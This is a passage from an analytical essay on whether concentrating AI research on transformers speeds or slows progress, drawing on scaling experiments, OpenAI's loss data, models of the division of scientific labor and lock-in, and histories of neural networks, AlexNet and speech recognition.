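The team then trained models of increasing size from three families: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four early components restored, and an LSTM of the kind available in 2012. The fitted scaling exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer thus changed scaling considerably, but years of changes to the transformer's components barely affected it. Within the experiments, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss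 became harder to reach.

The curves imply a 352-fold gain from moving to transformers when extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. A change in how developers divide computing power between model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had recommended spending most of any increase in computing power on larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that size and data should grow together. All the remaining changes contribute a factor of about 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold.

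Because these gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms. On that scale, moving to transformers accounts for 72% of the reconstructed total, and rebalancing model size against data brings the share to 88%. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times the reconstructed total. Better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or errors in the fitted exponents could explain the difference.

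The size of the reported gain also depends on which model's compute one holds fixed. The published exponents for the LSTM and the retro transformer imply that a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations using roughly a 230th as many. But an LSTM would need roughly 1,400 times as many operations to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²². The larger number is close to the 1,309 that the team reports for its two main changes, so the team's figure seems to describe how far behind an LSTM would be today. It does not mean that a 2023 developer could have matched an LSTM with a thousandth of the compute.

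The small scale of the experiments is a more serious reason for caution. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, while the systems in question have billions, and the 2023 compute budget is tens of thousands of times larger than that of the largest experiment. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. When the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two main changes accounted for most of the progress throughout that range, so that finding is better supported than the size of the total gain.

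The comparison may also have understated how well LSTMs can perform. The LSTM had only one layer, though the team found that a second layer made it worse at these sizes. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They accept that extensive tuning might improve the LSTM's curve. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from concentration itself, since transformers received most of the attention. The retro transformer scaled almost as well as the modern one, which suggests this effect is not large. The experiments also left out newer recurrent networks such as xLSTM, so they do not show that today's alternatives scale as badly as the LSTM did.

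### Refining a design or replacing it

These results support concentration in one respect. Moving to transformers produced a gain of about 8-fold in small experiments and hundreds-fold at the scale of 2023, and developers reached that scale because they kept building larger versions of one kind of model. The computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If the field had put the same effort into components but kept its models small, it would have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the apparently steady stream of better algorithms may mostly be the result of growing investment amplifying the gains from a few of them.

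The same results also show the value of exploration. The largest gain came from changing the design, and a field that had only refined and enlarged LSTMs would have missed it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures. One transition is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that scale and a new architecture can each add much more when combined with the other.

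Refinement may also be worth more than the ablations suggest. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe, built up over time, that is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those used for the leading open-weight base models. The startup matched one of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the compute and for about $0.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues' study covers innovations only through 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although those models cost more to run.

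The measured speed of progress also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. A method can therefore show rapid measured progress even if it has not improved recently. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers this a minor problem in practice, because companies probably compare new methods with their own from a few months earlier. If so, the distortion has little time to build up for them, but it can still build up for outsiders who compare today's models with those of 2012.

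Scale dependence also makes good ideas hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors, which a university group can afford. At that scale, the method in the table would have looked worse than the one it was meant to replace. A careful group could instead train models of several sizes and check whether the new method improves faster with scale. This worked for transformers and LSTMs, whose curves already had clearly different slopes below 30 million parameters. For a smaller difference, the uncertainty in the slope might be too large to justify an expensive test. The companies with enough hardware to run that test also have the most to gain from their present approach. Concentration therefore funds large experiments but leaves only a few organisations able to choose which ones to run.

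### OpenAI's loss record

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that pretraining has started to improve much faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers track progress by log-perplexity, another name for loss, and published the company's own measurements. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

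According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Most of the improvement is recent. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

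In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fixed scaling law would not produce such a break if computing power grew at a steady rate. Each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the reducible loss by the same percentage, so the yearly drops would get slightly smaller as that loss shrank.

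Something evidently changed, but the chart doesn't show what, because it plots loss against the date. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. A 19% drop in reducible loss would look the same on OpenAI's chart whether the developer used ten times as much computing power with the old design or the same computing power with a design ten times as efficient. A larger share of code in the training data could also lower the loss, since the test consists of code. OpenAI has not disclosed the models' architectures, and if GPT-6 Astra does use looping, OpenAI may have introduced a new design and larger training runs at the same time.

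gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no new paradigm. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, this LessWrong contributor argues, while its research and its supply of chips kept growing. When the company solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary improvements at once and run several larger training runs in quick succession. This fits the timing of the break. But it does not rule out a change of architecture, which could have been one of those improvements.

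Part of the break could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. Such a change could not explain a break in 2026, however. The held-out sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's, and noted that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight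 models improve 52%* that, for open-weight models, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as at the frontier.

Capability scores have not tracked pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures after reasoning models appeared in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which a test of single-token predictions does not measure.

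The capability gains of 2024 and 2025 are better evidence than the loss record that developers can make fast progress without replacing the transformer. The gains came from a new kind of training on top of an existing architecture. Laboratories could adopt this training while keeping their existing models, software and chips.

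## How concentration slows progress

When most of a field works on one approach, each additional researcher tends to add less than the one before, while the same person might give a neglected approach its first serious test. Philosophers and economists have modeled this trade-off. Most of their models hold the number of researchers fixed, so they leave out the extra money that language models have brought into AI. The models show that concentration can slow a field down, but a different assumption can easily reverse that result.

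### The best division of effort

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) imagines a group of chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build toy models and guess. Crystallography gives each chemist the better chance, so they all choose it. But only model building could have solved this problem, so they never find the answer. Each chemist chose reasonably, but the group would have done better with a few model builders.

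Kitcher gives continental drift as one example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence.

His model gives each method a return function, the chance that it succeeds with n people working on it. One version is

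chance of success = p · (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add up. With N researchers in all, the total is highest when one more person would add equally to either method:

p₁ · e^(−kn) = p₂ · e^(−k(N − n))

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the number who should use method 1:

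n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Some people should therefore work on the weaker method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. A large field, methods that respond quickly to effort, and a small difference in promise each make this more likely.

Two approaches to AI could both succeed, so it is more realistic to treat them as independent. In an illustrative field of 100 researchers, n work on approach A and m on approach B, with these chances of success:

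A: 0.8 · (1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.3 · (1 − e^(−m/20))

Putting everyone on A gives a 79.5% chance of success. With 70 people on A and 30 on B, A's chance drops only to 77.6%, while B's rises from zero to 23.3%. Both fail with probability 0.224 × 0.767, or 17.2%, so the chance of at least one success is 82.8%. The best split, 72 to 28, is hardly any better. The gain is modest, and it depends on the assumptions:

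| Assumption | All 100 on A | 70 on A, 30 on B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B succeed independently | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| B can succeed only if A does too | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| A needs at least 90 researchers | 80% | 38.6% |

If approach B works only when approach A does too, moving people to B is a waste. The success of different AI approaches is probably partly correlated. A shortage of good text would hold back state-space models and text diffusion models as well as ordinary transformers, because all of them learn from text. A world model trained on video would be a better hedge against that shortage, though it would probably still depend on gradient descent and a lot of computing power.

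In the hypothetical case in the last row, A has an 80% chance of success with 90 or more researchers but only a 20% chance with fewer. The 70/30 split then cuts the chance of success by more than half. But putting 90 people on A and 10 on B gives 82.4%, slightly better than the 80% from putting everyone on A. A field can pursue a minority approach without lowering its chance of success, as long as the main approach keeps its critical mass.

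Kitcher reached a similar conclusion by assuming S-shaped returns, where the first few people working on a method achieve little, then progress accelerates and later levels off. If each of two methods can reach its full potential with less than half the community, the community should support both. If a method needs everyone, they should all join the better one. In AI, critical mass may depend more on chips than on people, because some methods show their advantage only at large scale.

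The best split also depends on the size of the field. With the original curves, a field of fewer than about 45 researchers should put all of them on A. Beyond that size, about half of any additional researchers should go to B, because A is nearing its ceiling, so the share working on alternatives should rise as the field grows. AI has grown very fast, but the share of papers on language models has risen instead. That would be a mistake only if returns in AI diminish in the same way, and larger budgets may have kept making further progress possible on the main approach.

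The dispute over whether language models can lead to general intelligence is partly a dispute about what is true, and Kitcher modelled such cases separately. Two rival theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, adding up to 1. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided that the true theory overcomes its current problems, which happens with probability p. Dividing is better when

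p · u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) · u₁

With p at 0.8 and u₂ half of u₁, this holds as long as the likelier theory's probability is below 70%. So someone who is 95% sure that language models will suffice and someone who considers it a close call can both be right, given their beliefs, to recommend different budgets.

### Whether researchers find that division themselves

Researchers also want credit, and Kitcher showed that this can help spread them across approaches. Suppose there is a prize for solving the problem, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Researchers then leave a crowded approach when another gives them a better chance of winning. In the illustration, if each approach had its own prize, 81 researchers would end up on A and 19 on B. Their chance of success would be 82.5%, which is most of what a perfect planner could achieve.

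The mechanism can fail when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers. One person who leaves the main approach accomplishes almost nothing alone, so a large community can get stuck even if a group that left together would do well. Kitcher's remedy is laboratory directors who can take many people with them. LeCun is attempting roughly this with his company AMI.

Michael Strevens (2003) developed the approach further. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes two of his reward schemes. One rewards scientists according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. The other, the priority rule, gives the whole reward to the first person to finish. Strevens argued that the priority rule brings a community close to the best division of labor.

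Both philosophers assumed that scientists know every project's return function and how many colleagues work on it. Muldoon and Weisberg tested the second assumption by simulating 500 scientists who chose between two projects. The projects had the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. The scientists were placed on a map where distance represented difficulty of communication. With full information, the simulation matched Strevens's results. When scientists could see only colleagues within 12 units, an area covering a little over a third of the map, they were severely misallocated, with most choosing the easier project. Below 7 units, or about an eighth of the map, nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who see only a few colleagues underestimate how many people already work on the easier project.

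AI researchers also have limited information, since companies rarely disclose which architectures they are testing, and nobody knows how much progress each approach would yield for a given amount of work. Good incentives may therefore not be enough to make researchers divide their work well. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that institutions inside and outside science also determine whether a community does so. For example, a public funder could reserve money for unpopular approaches instead of waiting for individual researchers to find them attractive.

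### Abandoning a good idea too early

A field can also start with several approaches and drop the best one because of bad luck. Kevin Zollman's models (2007, 2010) describe scientists who learn from their own results and those of their contacts, and use whichever treatment looks better. If everyone stops using a treatment, no new evidence about it arrives, so an early mistake can become permanent. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) summarise the lesson that tightly connected groups with uniform methods amplify their earliest results and may settle on an inferior option before its rivals get a fair test.

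Suppose an established treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. Five clinics each try the new one on ten patients. If they pool their results and drop the new treatment when fewer than half of the 50 patients recover, there is about a 6% chance that they all drop it. If each clinic looks only at its own patients, each has a 17% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all five do is about one in 8,000. The clinics learn more slowly this way, because one that drops the new treatment will keep using the worse one until it hears from the others.

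Singer and Garzino Demo use research on the cause of stomach ulcers as a historical example. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on a bacterial cause nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and their line of work eventually produced decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible.

Keeping groups apart helps mainly when evidence is scarce. If each clinic had treated 100 patients, the pooled results would almost never have been misleading, and separation would only have delayed the right answer. Small AI experiments are easy to repeat, so being misled by chance is probably not the main danger there. But repeating them does not reveal the advantage of methods that do better only at scale.

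### Why companies neglect technologies for later use

Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, explained why there can be too little variety even when companies know the odds. In his simplest example, a scientist divides time between a technology already in use and one that may replace it later. Improving the current technology earns money at once, while improving the alternative earns nothing until the switch, and by then someone else may have produced a better version.

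Let x be the share of time spent on the current technology, and h(x) the chance that this time produces an improvement. The alternative takes over in the second period with probability p, and other people improve on the scientist's work before then with probability v. The scientist chooses x so that

h′(x) · [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x) · p(1 − v)

Each side is the expected return from spending slightly more time on one technology. The 1 on the left is the immediate income, which the alternative cannot provide. As v approaches 1, the right-hand bracket approaches zero, and the scientist stops working on the alternative.

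Society also benefits when others build on the work. If each improvement raises quality by a factor of 1 + λ, the best choice for society adds (1 − p)v(1 + λ) to the left-hand bracket and pv(1 + λ) to the right-hand side, still multiplied by h′(1 − x). The gap between the two choices can be large. For illustration, let the chance of an improvement grow with the square root of the time spent, with p at 0.5 and λ at 0.2:

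| Chance that others improve on the work | Scientist's share for the alternative | Best share for society |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 12.1% |

Competitors in AI overtake each other's models within months, so the field is closer to the bottom row. The result assumes that later inventors pay nothing to the inventors whose work they build on. Acemoglu notes that patents generally allow this, and that full compensation would be absurd in practice because makers of lasers would owe royalties to Einstein. A company that keeps a method secret retains more of the benefit, so secrecy weakens the mechanism.

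Acemoglu suggests that diversity among researchers partly makes up for the shortfall in work on a neglected technology. Some researchers have skills that suit it, some are more optimistic about it, and some care less about money. A field that recruits people with similar training and beliefs would lose this protection.

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, doubts that people avoid neglected technologies because they fear being overtaken. He thinks a lack of colleagues may matter more. Good electric cars, for example, needed better batteries, which required a large group of researchers who could learn from one another. If so, more competition in a neglected area would attract people. In Kortum's simplified model, where inventing is easier in the neglected technology, a planner who cared enough about the future would move every researcher there. The problem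 would then be concentration on the wrong technology, and spreading researchers evenly would only partly fix it.

Acemoglu also warns against judging from hindsight. Several cases in which more variety would have helped do not prove that variety was the better choice at the time, because many other alternatives would have failed.

### How an early lead can lock a technology in

An early lead can also strengthen itself. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis) describes one of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B becomes better after thirty adoptions. The payoffs could be, for instance, 10 + n for A and 4 + 3n for B, where n is the number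 of earlier adopters in tens.

| Earlier adopters of the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, while B's payoff stays at 4. After 100 people have chosen A, it yields 20. B would have yielded 34 if those 100 people had chosen it instead, but nobody has tried it. The shared tools and improvements that speed up work on transformers create the same kind of increasing returns, so the same mechanism can both speed up progress and keep alternatives out.

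Which technology wins can also depend on chance. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models adopters who arrive in random order, half naturally preferring technology A and half preferring B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives how large a technology's lead must be to outweigh the other group's preference, after which everyone chooses that technology. If the preference is worth 5 points and each earlier adopter adds half a point to a technology's value, the required lead is 11 adopters. From an even start, reaching it takes 121 adoptions on average. A technology that is five adopters ahead has a 73% chance of winning.

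If each adopter adds a full point, a lead of six is decisive, and the contest ends after 36 adoptions on average. Robin Cowan's dissertation, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, likewise found in simulations that stronger learning effects led to earlier lock-in and made an inferior technology more likely to win.

Real examples are harder to establish. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that typists were stuck with an inferior keyboard, the QWERTY layout of the 1870s. Few people learned August Dvorak's 1930s layout because few machines had it, and few machines had it because few people had learned it. David repeated a claim that retraining paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute this account in *Path Dependence* (1998) and report no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets. If retraining had paid off that quickly, any large employer could have profited by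 retraining its own typists, whatever other firms did.

Liebowitz and Margolis say that writers on lock-in fail to separate several claims. History can influence an outcome without making it worse. A choice can also look wrong in hindsight although nobody could have known better at the time. The market has failed only when people stay with a worse option despite knowing of a better one that is worth the cost of switching. So if another approach reaches general capability first, that alone will not prove that today's concentration on language models was an avoidable mistake.

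They also describe how Sony lost its head start in home video recorders. Its Betamax machines almost monopolised the American market for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months, mainly because its tapes recorded for longer.

Nuclear power looks more like lock-in. Cowan (1990) traced the dominance of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, to the US Navy's early choice of them for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched. Cowan says light water is considered inferior, but the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that it outperformed the other designs in government experimental and demonstration rounds. The study also reports that customers had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity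 before the first full-scale commercial plants came online. These customers had no real figures for construction and operating costs. This supports Cowan's account of how a technology becomes entrenched, even if light water was the best choice.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit them looks like a failure, which can delay progress. Hooker expects specialised chips to worsen the problem by making it more expensive to try less common approaches.

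A new architecture could need half as many operations as a transformer to reach the same performance and still take twice as long to train, if existing chips perform those operations at a quarter of the speed. A developer who compares costs will then choose the transformer. A chip built for the new architecture could reverse the result, but chip makers have little reason to design one for an architecture without users. Software built for attention, such as FlashAttention, adds to the transformer's speed advantage.

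This disadvantage grows the further an approach departs from the present paradigm. Looped models and most text diffusion models are transformers, so they can use much of the same hardware and software. Brain-inspired methods that replace gradient descent would benefit much less from existing tools. The hardware lottery therefore explains the neglect of the most unusual approaches better than it explains the lack of a particular variation on the transformer.

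Benchmarks can favour the dominant paradigm too. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that leaderboards constrain innovation because a high ranking attracts investment, skilled staff and customers. They object that the tests rank single models and not teams of AI agents, but the same pressure could work against a new architecture. An early system that learned from very little data but wrote poorly might rank low on tests designed around chatbots, and its developers would have trouble raising money for a larger version.

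Career incentives probably reinforce the pattern, although there is less direct evidence for this. Someone who knows the standard tools can work for many employers, while only a few need expertise in an unusual architecture. Each company that adopts the standard tools makes them more worthwhile to learn, as in Arthur's model. Young researchers also have reason to avoid unusual projects, which may take years to produce results and which reviewers may undervalue.

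### Whether a better rival would break through

Liebowitz and Margolis answer Arthur that if a technology is better in the long run, its owner can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. In Arthur's example, if each adopter's payoff is fixed from the day of adoption, B's owner would have to pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 points to make B as attractive as A. With 100 adopters in all, B would be worth about 390 points more than A, so the subsidy would be well worth paying.

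If B starts late, when A already has 100 adopters and yields 20, B's owner would have to subsidise 54 people, by a total of about 435 points. New adopters as a group would gain from the switch only if more than about 160 of them were still to come. With fewer, staying with A would be better, although starting with B would have been better still.

The subsidy also requires someone to own the technology. Arthur assumed that technologies were openly available and that nobody could control their price. Published AI architectures nearly fit these assumptions, because a company that paid to develop one would share the benefits with its competitors. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a related model by Cowan in which every trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about its merits. Private users would experiment too little because, unlike a planner, they would not count the value of that knowledge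 to later users.

Laboratories can get around this problem by exploring alternatives privately. If The Information's report about GPT-6 Astra is right, OpenAI adopted looping without announcing it. Investors have also funded world-model companies, and several developers have added recurrent layers to save money. Capable companies are evidently willing to adopt an alternative that is fairly cheap to test and soon recovers its cost.

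An approach is in a weaker position if it would lose money for years or if its advantage appears only at great scale. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument holds only if somebody knows that the rival is better and can profit from knowing it. For an untested approach to general capability, possibly nobody knows, and finding out could cost as much as a leading laboratory's largest training run.

Secrecy can also either help or hinder exploration. In Zollman's models, limited communication can protect a good idea, because one group's disappointing result does not persuade all the others to give up. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, limited communication crowds people into the easier project. AI laboratories may also repeat one another's failed experiments without knowing it. Comparing these effects would require records of ideas that companies tried and dropped, which they seldom publish.

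## What earlier shifts between approaches show

In older cases, unlike current ones, the neglected approach has usually been tested by now. Neural networks lost most of their support in the 1960s, recovered in the 1980s, fell behind again and then became the dominant approach in AI. It is harder to establish why they did badly in the meantime. Concentration on a rival probably delayed a neglected approach if what it lacked was researchers. If it lacked computing power or data, more researchers could have done little until these became available, and the field lost little by working on something else.

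### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In 1958 the US Navy's Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. It added up weighted inputs and adjusted the weights when it gave a wrong answer. In one demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and got 97 of 100 trials correct. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a later machine to walk, talk and be conscious. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) points out that the perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles.

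Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the machine's limits, in 1969. The best-known limit concerns "exclusive or", where a unit should fire if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the unit fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

To compute exclusive-or, a single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then their sum is greater than 2θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off. A second layer solves the problem, because an extra unit can detect that both inputs are on and suppress the output. At the time, nobody had a good way to train several layers. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic guess about such networks, without proof,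 but many readers took the book as a refutation of the whole approach.

Olazaran's dates do not fit well with the usual story that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. Papert himself compared that story to a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, an essay available from Daily Papert. The Stanford Research Institute's group gave up neural networks when its money ran out in 1966, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had also turned to other work before the book appeared. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until his death in 1971, but from the mid-1960s he could not get money for a large project.

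By then the rival approach, symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and rules, dominated American research. Its main backer was the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA), which provided about 75% of US funding for AI between 1964 and 1974. ARPA could give a project hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, while ONR had $40,000 or $50,000. According to a history of AI in Communications of the ACM, early military research money went disproportionately to MIT and Stanford. A few people in one agency could therefore largely decide which approach American researchers pursued.

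Scattered individuals kept neural network research going through the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Many of them worked closer to neuroscience or psychology than to AI. Europe was relatively strong in the field, and the Lighthill report of 1973, a review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, covered brain-like models about as much as symbolic AI. The approach survived partly because other disciplines and countries had their own budgets.

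Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, told Olazaran that more money would not have helped much, because the technology for a large machine did not exist. A comment on the LessWrong post *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that early computers saved expensive silicon by reusing one small circuit for every calculation, whereas neural hardware needed many circuits working in parallel.

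The lack of a method for training multilayer neural networks is better evidence that neglect mattered. Back-propagation, which works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error, can train small networks without special hardware. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only in 1986. If more people had been looking for a way to train several layers, the field might well have had one ten years earlier. Practical uses would probably not have come as much earlier, because the computers of the 1970s could not have trained networks large enough for difficult tasks.

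The revival was quick. Olazaran reports that a neural-network meeting in 1985 had 60 participants and its successor in 1986 had 160. A larger conference drew 1,500 people in 1987 and 2,200 a year later. DARPA now wanted to compare neural networks with symbolic AI. A study it sponsored had led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but it approved only $33 million over 28 months. DARPA's deputy director of research called the programme a gamble on the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", which he conceded theory did not support. The belief turned out to be right, but the necessary hardware and data were not available for more than twenty years.

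### AlexNet

Enthusiasm for neural networks faded again in the 1990s. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, could read handwritten digits by 1989, but most computer vision researchers preferred to design image features by hand and pass them to a simpler classifier. A few groups kept working on neural networks. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto.

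Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an error meant that the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network's 60 million adjustable weights and the fast code the team wrote to run convolutions on graphics chips.

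Training took five to six days on two graphics cards that had cost about $500 each when they came out in 2010. The run needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, based on about 1.4 billion operations to process an image, roughly three times that to learn from it, and 90 passes through 1.2 million images. The largest training runs in Patel and Han's study of pretraining used 20 times as many operations, and even those were small experiments.

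The ImageNet contest, with its large set of labelled photographs, began in 2010. A team could therefore have produced something like AlexNet perhaps two years before it appeared in 2012, but hardly ten. Most of the delay came from a lack of data and computing power, although wider interest in neural networks might have led someone to collect the data sooner. The switch to deep networks was even faster than the revival of the 1980s, and most teams in the 2013 contest used deep convolutional networks.

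### Speech recognition

Speech researchers concentrated on one method for longer. From the 1970s they increasingly relied on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly pieces of speech sounds. The software transcribes a recording by searching for the sequence that explains it best. A second component, usually a mixture of bell curves called a Gaussian mixture model, estimates how well each short slice of sound fits each state. The method dominated the field but still had much room for improvement. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud.

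Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, complained that the field's obsession with lower error was suppressing new ideas. Researchers had tuned the leading systems for years, so almost any sufficiently new method would do worse at first, and they would drop it. He described a successful line of work that had initially pushed the error rate up to 130%. This is possible because the word error rate is

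(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

A system that adds enough words can make more errors than the recording has words. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a journal article with the same title a year later.

Neural networks had been popular in speech research around 1990 but never clearly beat Gaussian mixtures. A few people continued to build hybrids that replaced the mixture with a network and kept the hidden Markov model. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues described one for transcribing news broadcasts. Brian Kingsbury, a member of that team, later helped bring deep networks into speech recognition at IBM.

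The change began in 2009 with a network of up to eight hidden layers. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that it was only slightly better than the best single system on a small standard test. That score alone would have been a weak reason to abandon decades of tuning, but researchers at Microsoft found that the two systems made very different mistakes and decided that the network was worth pursuing.

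By 2012, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had all had success with deep networks. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, collected their results on five large tasks:

| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with a deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
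| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | about 16% | 12.3% | 23% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The well-known Switchboard result is therefore the largest of five uneven gains. On the same test, the old method needed 2,000 hours of speech and a more elaborate procedure to reach an 18.6% error rate, so switching to the deep network helped as much as using more than six times the data.

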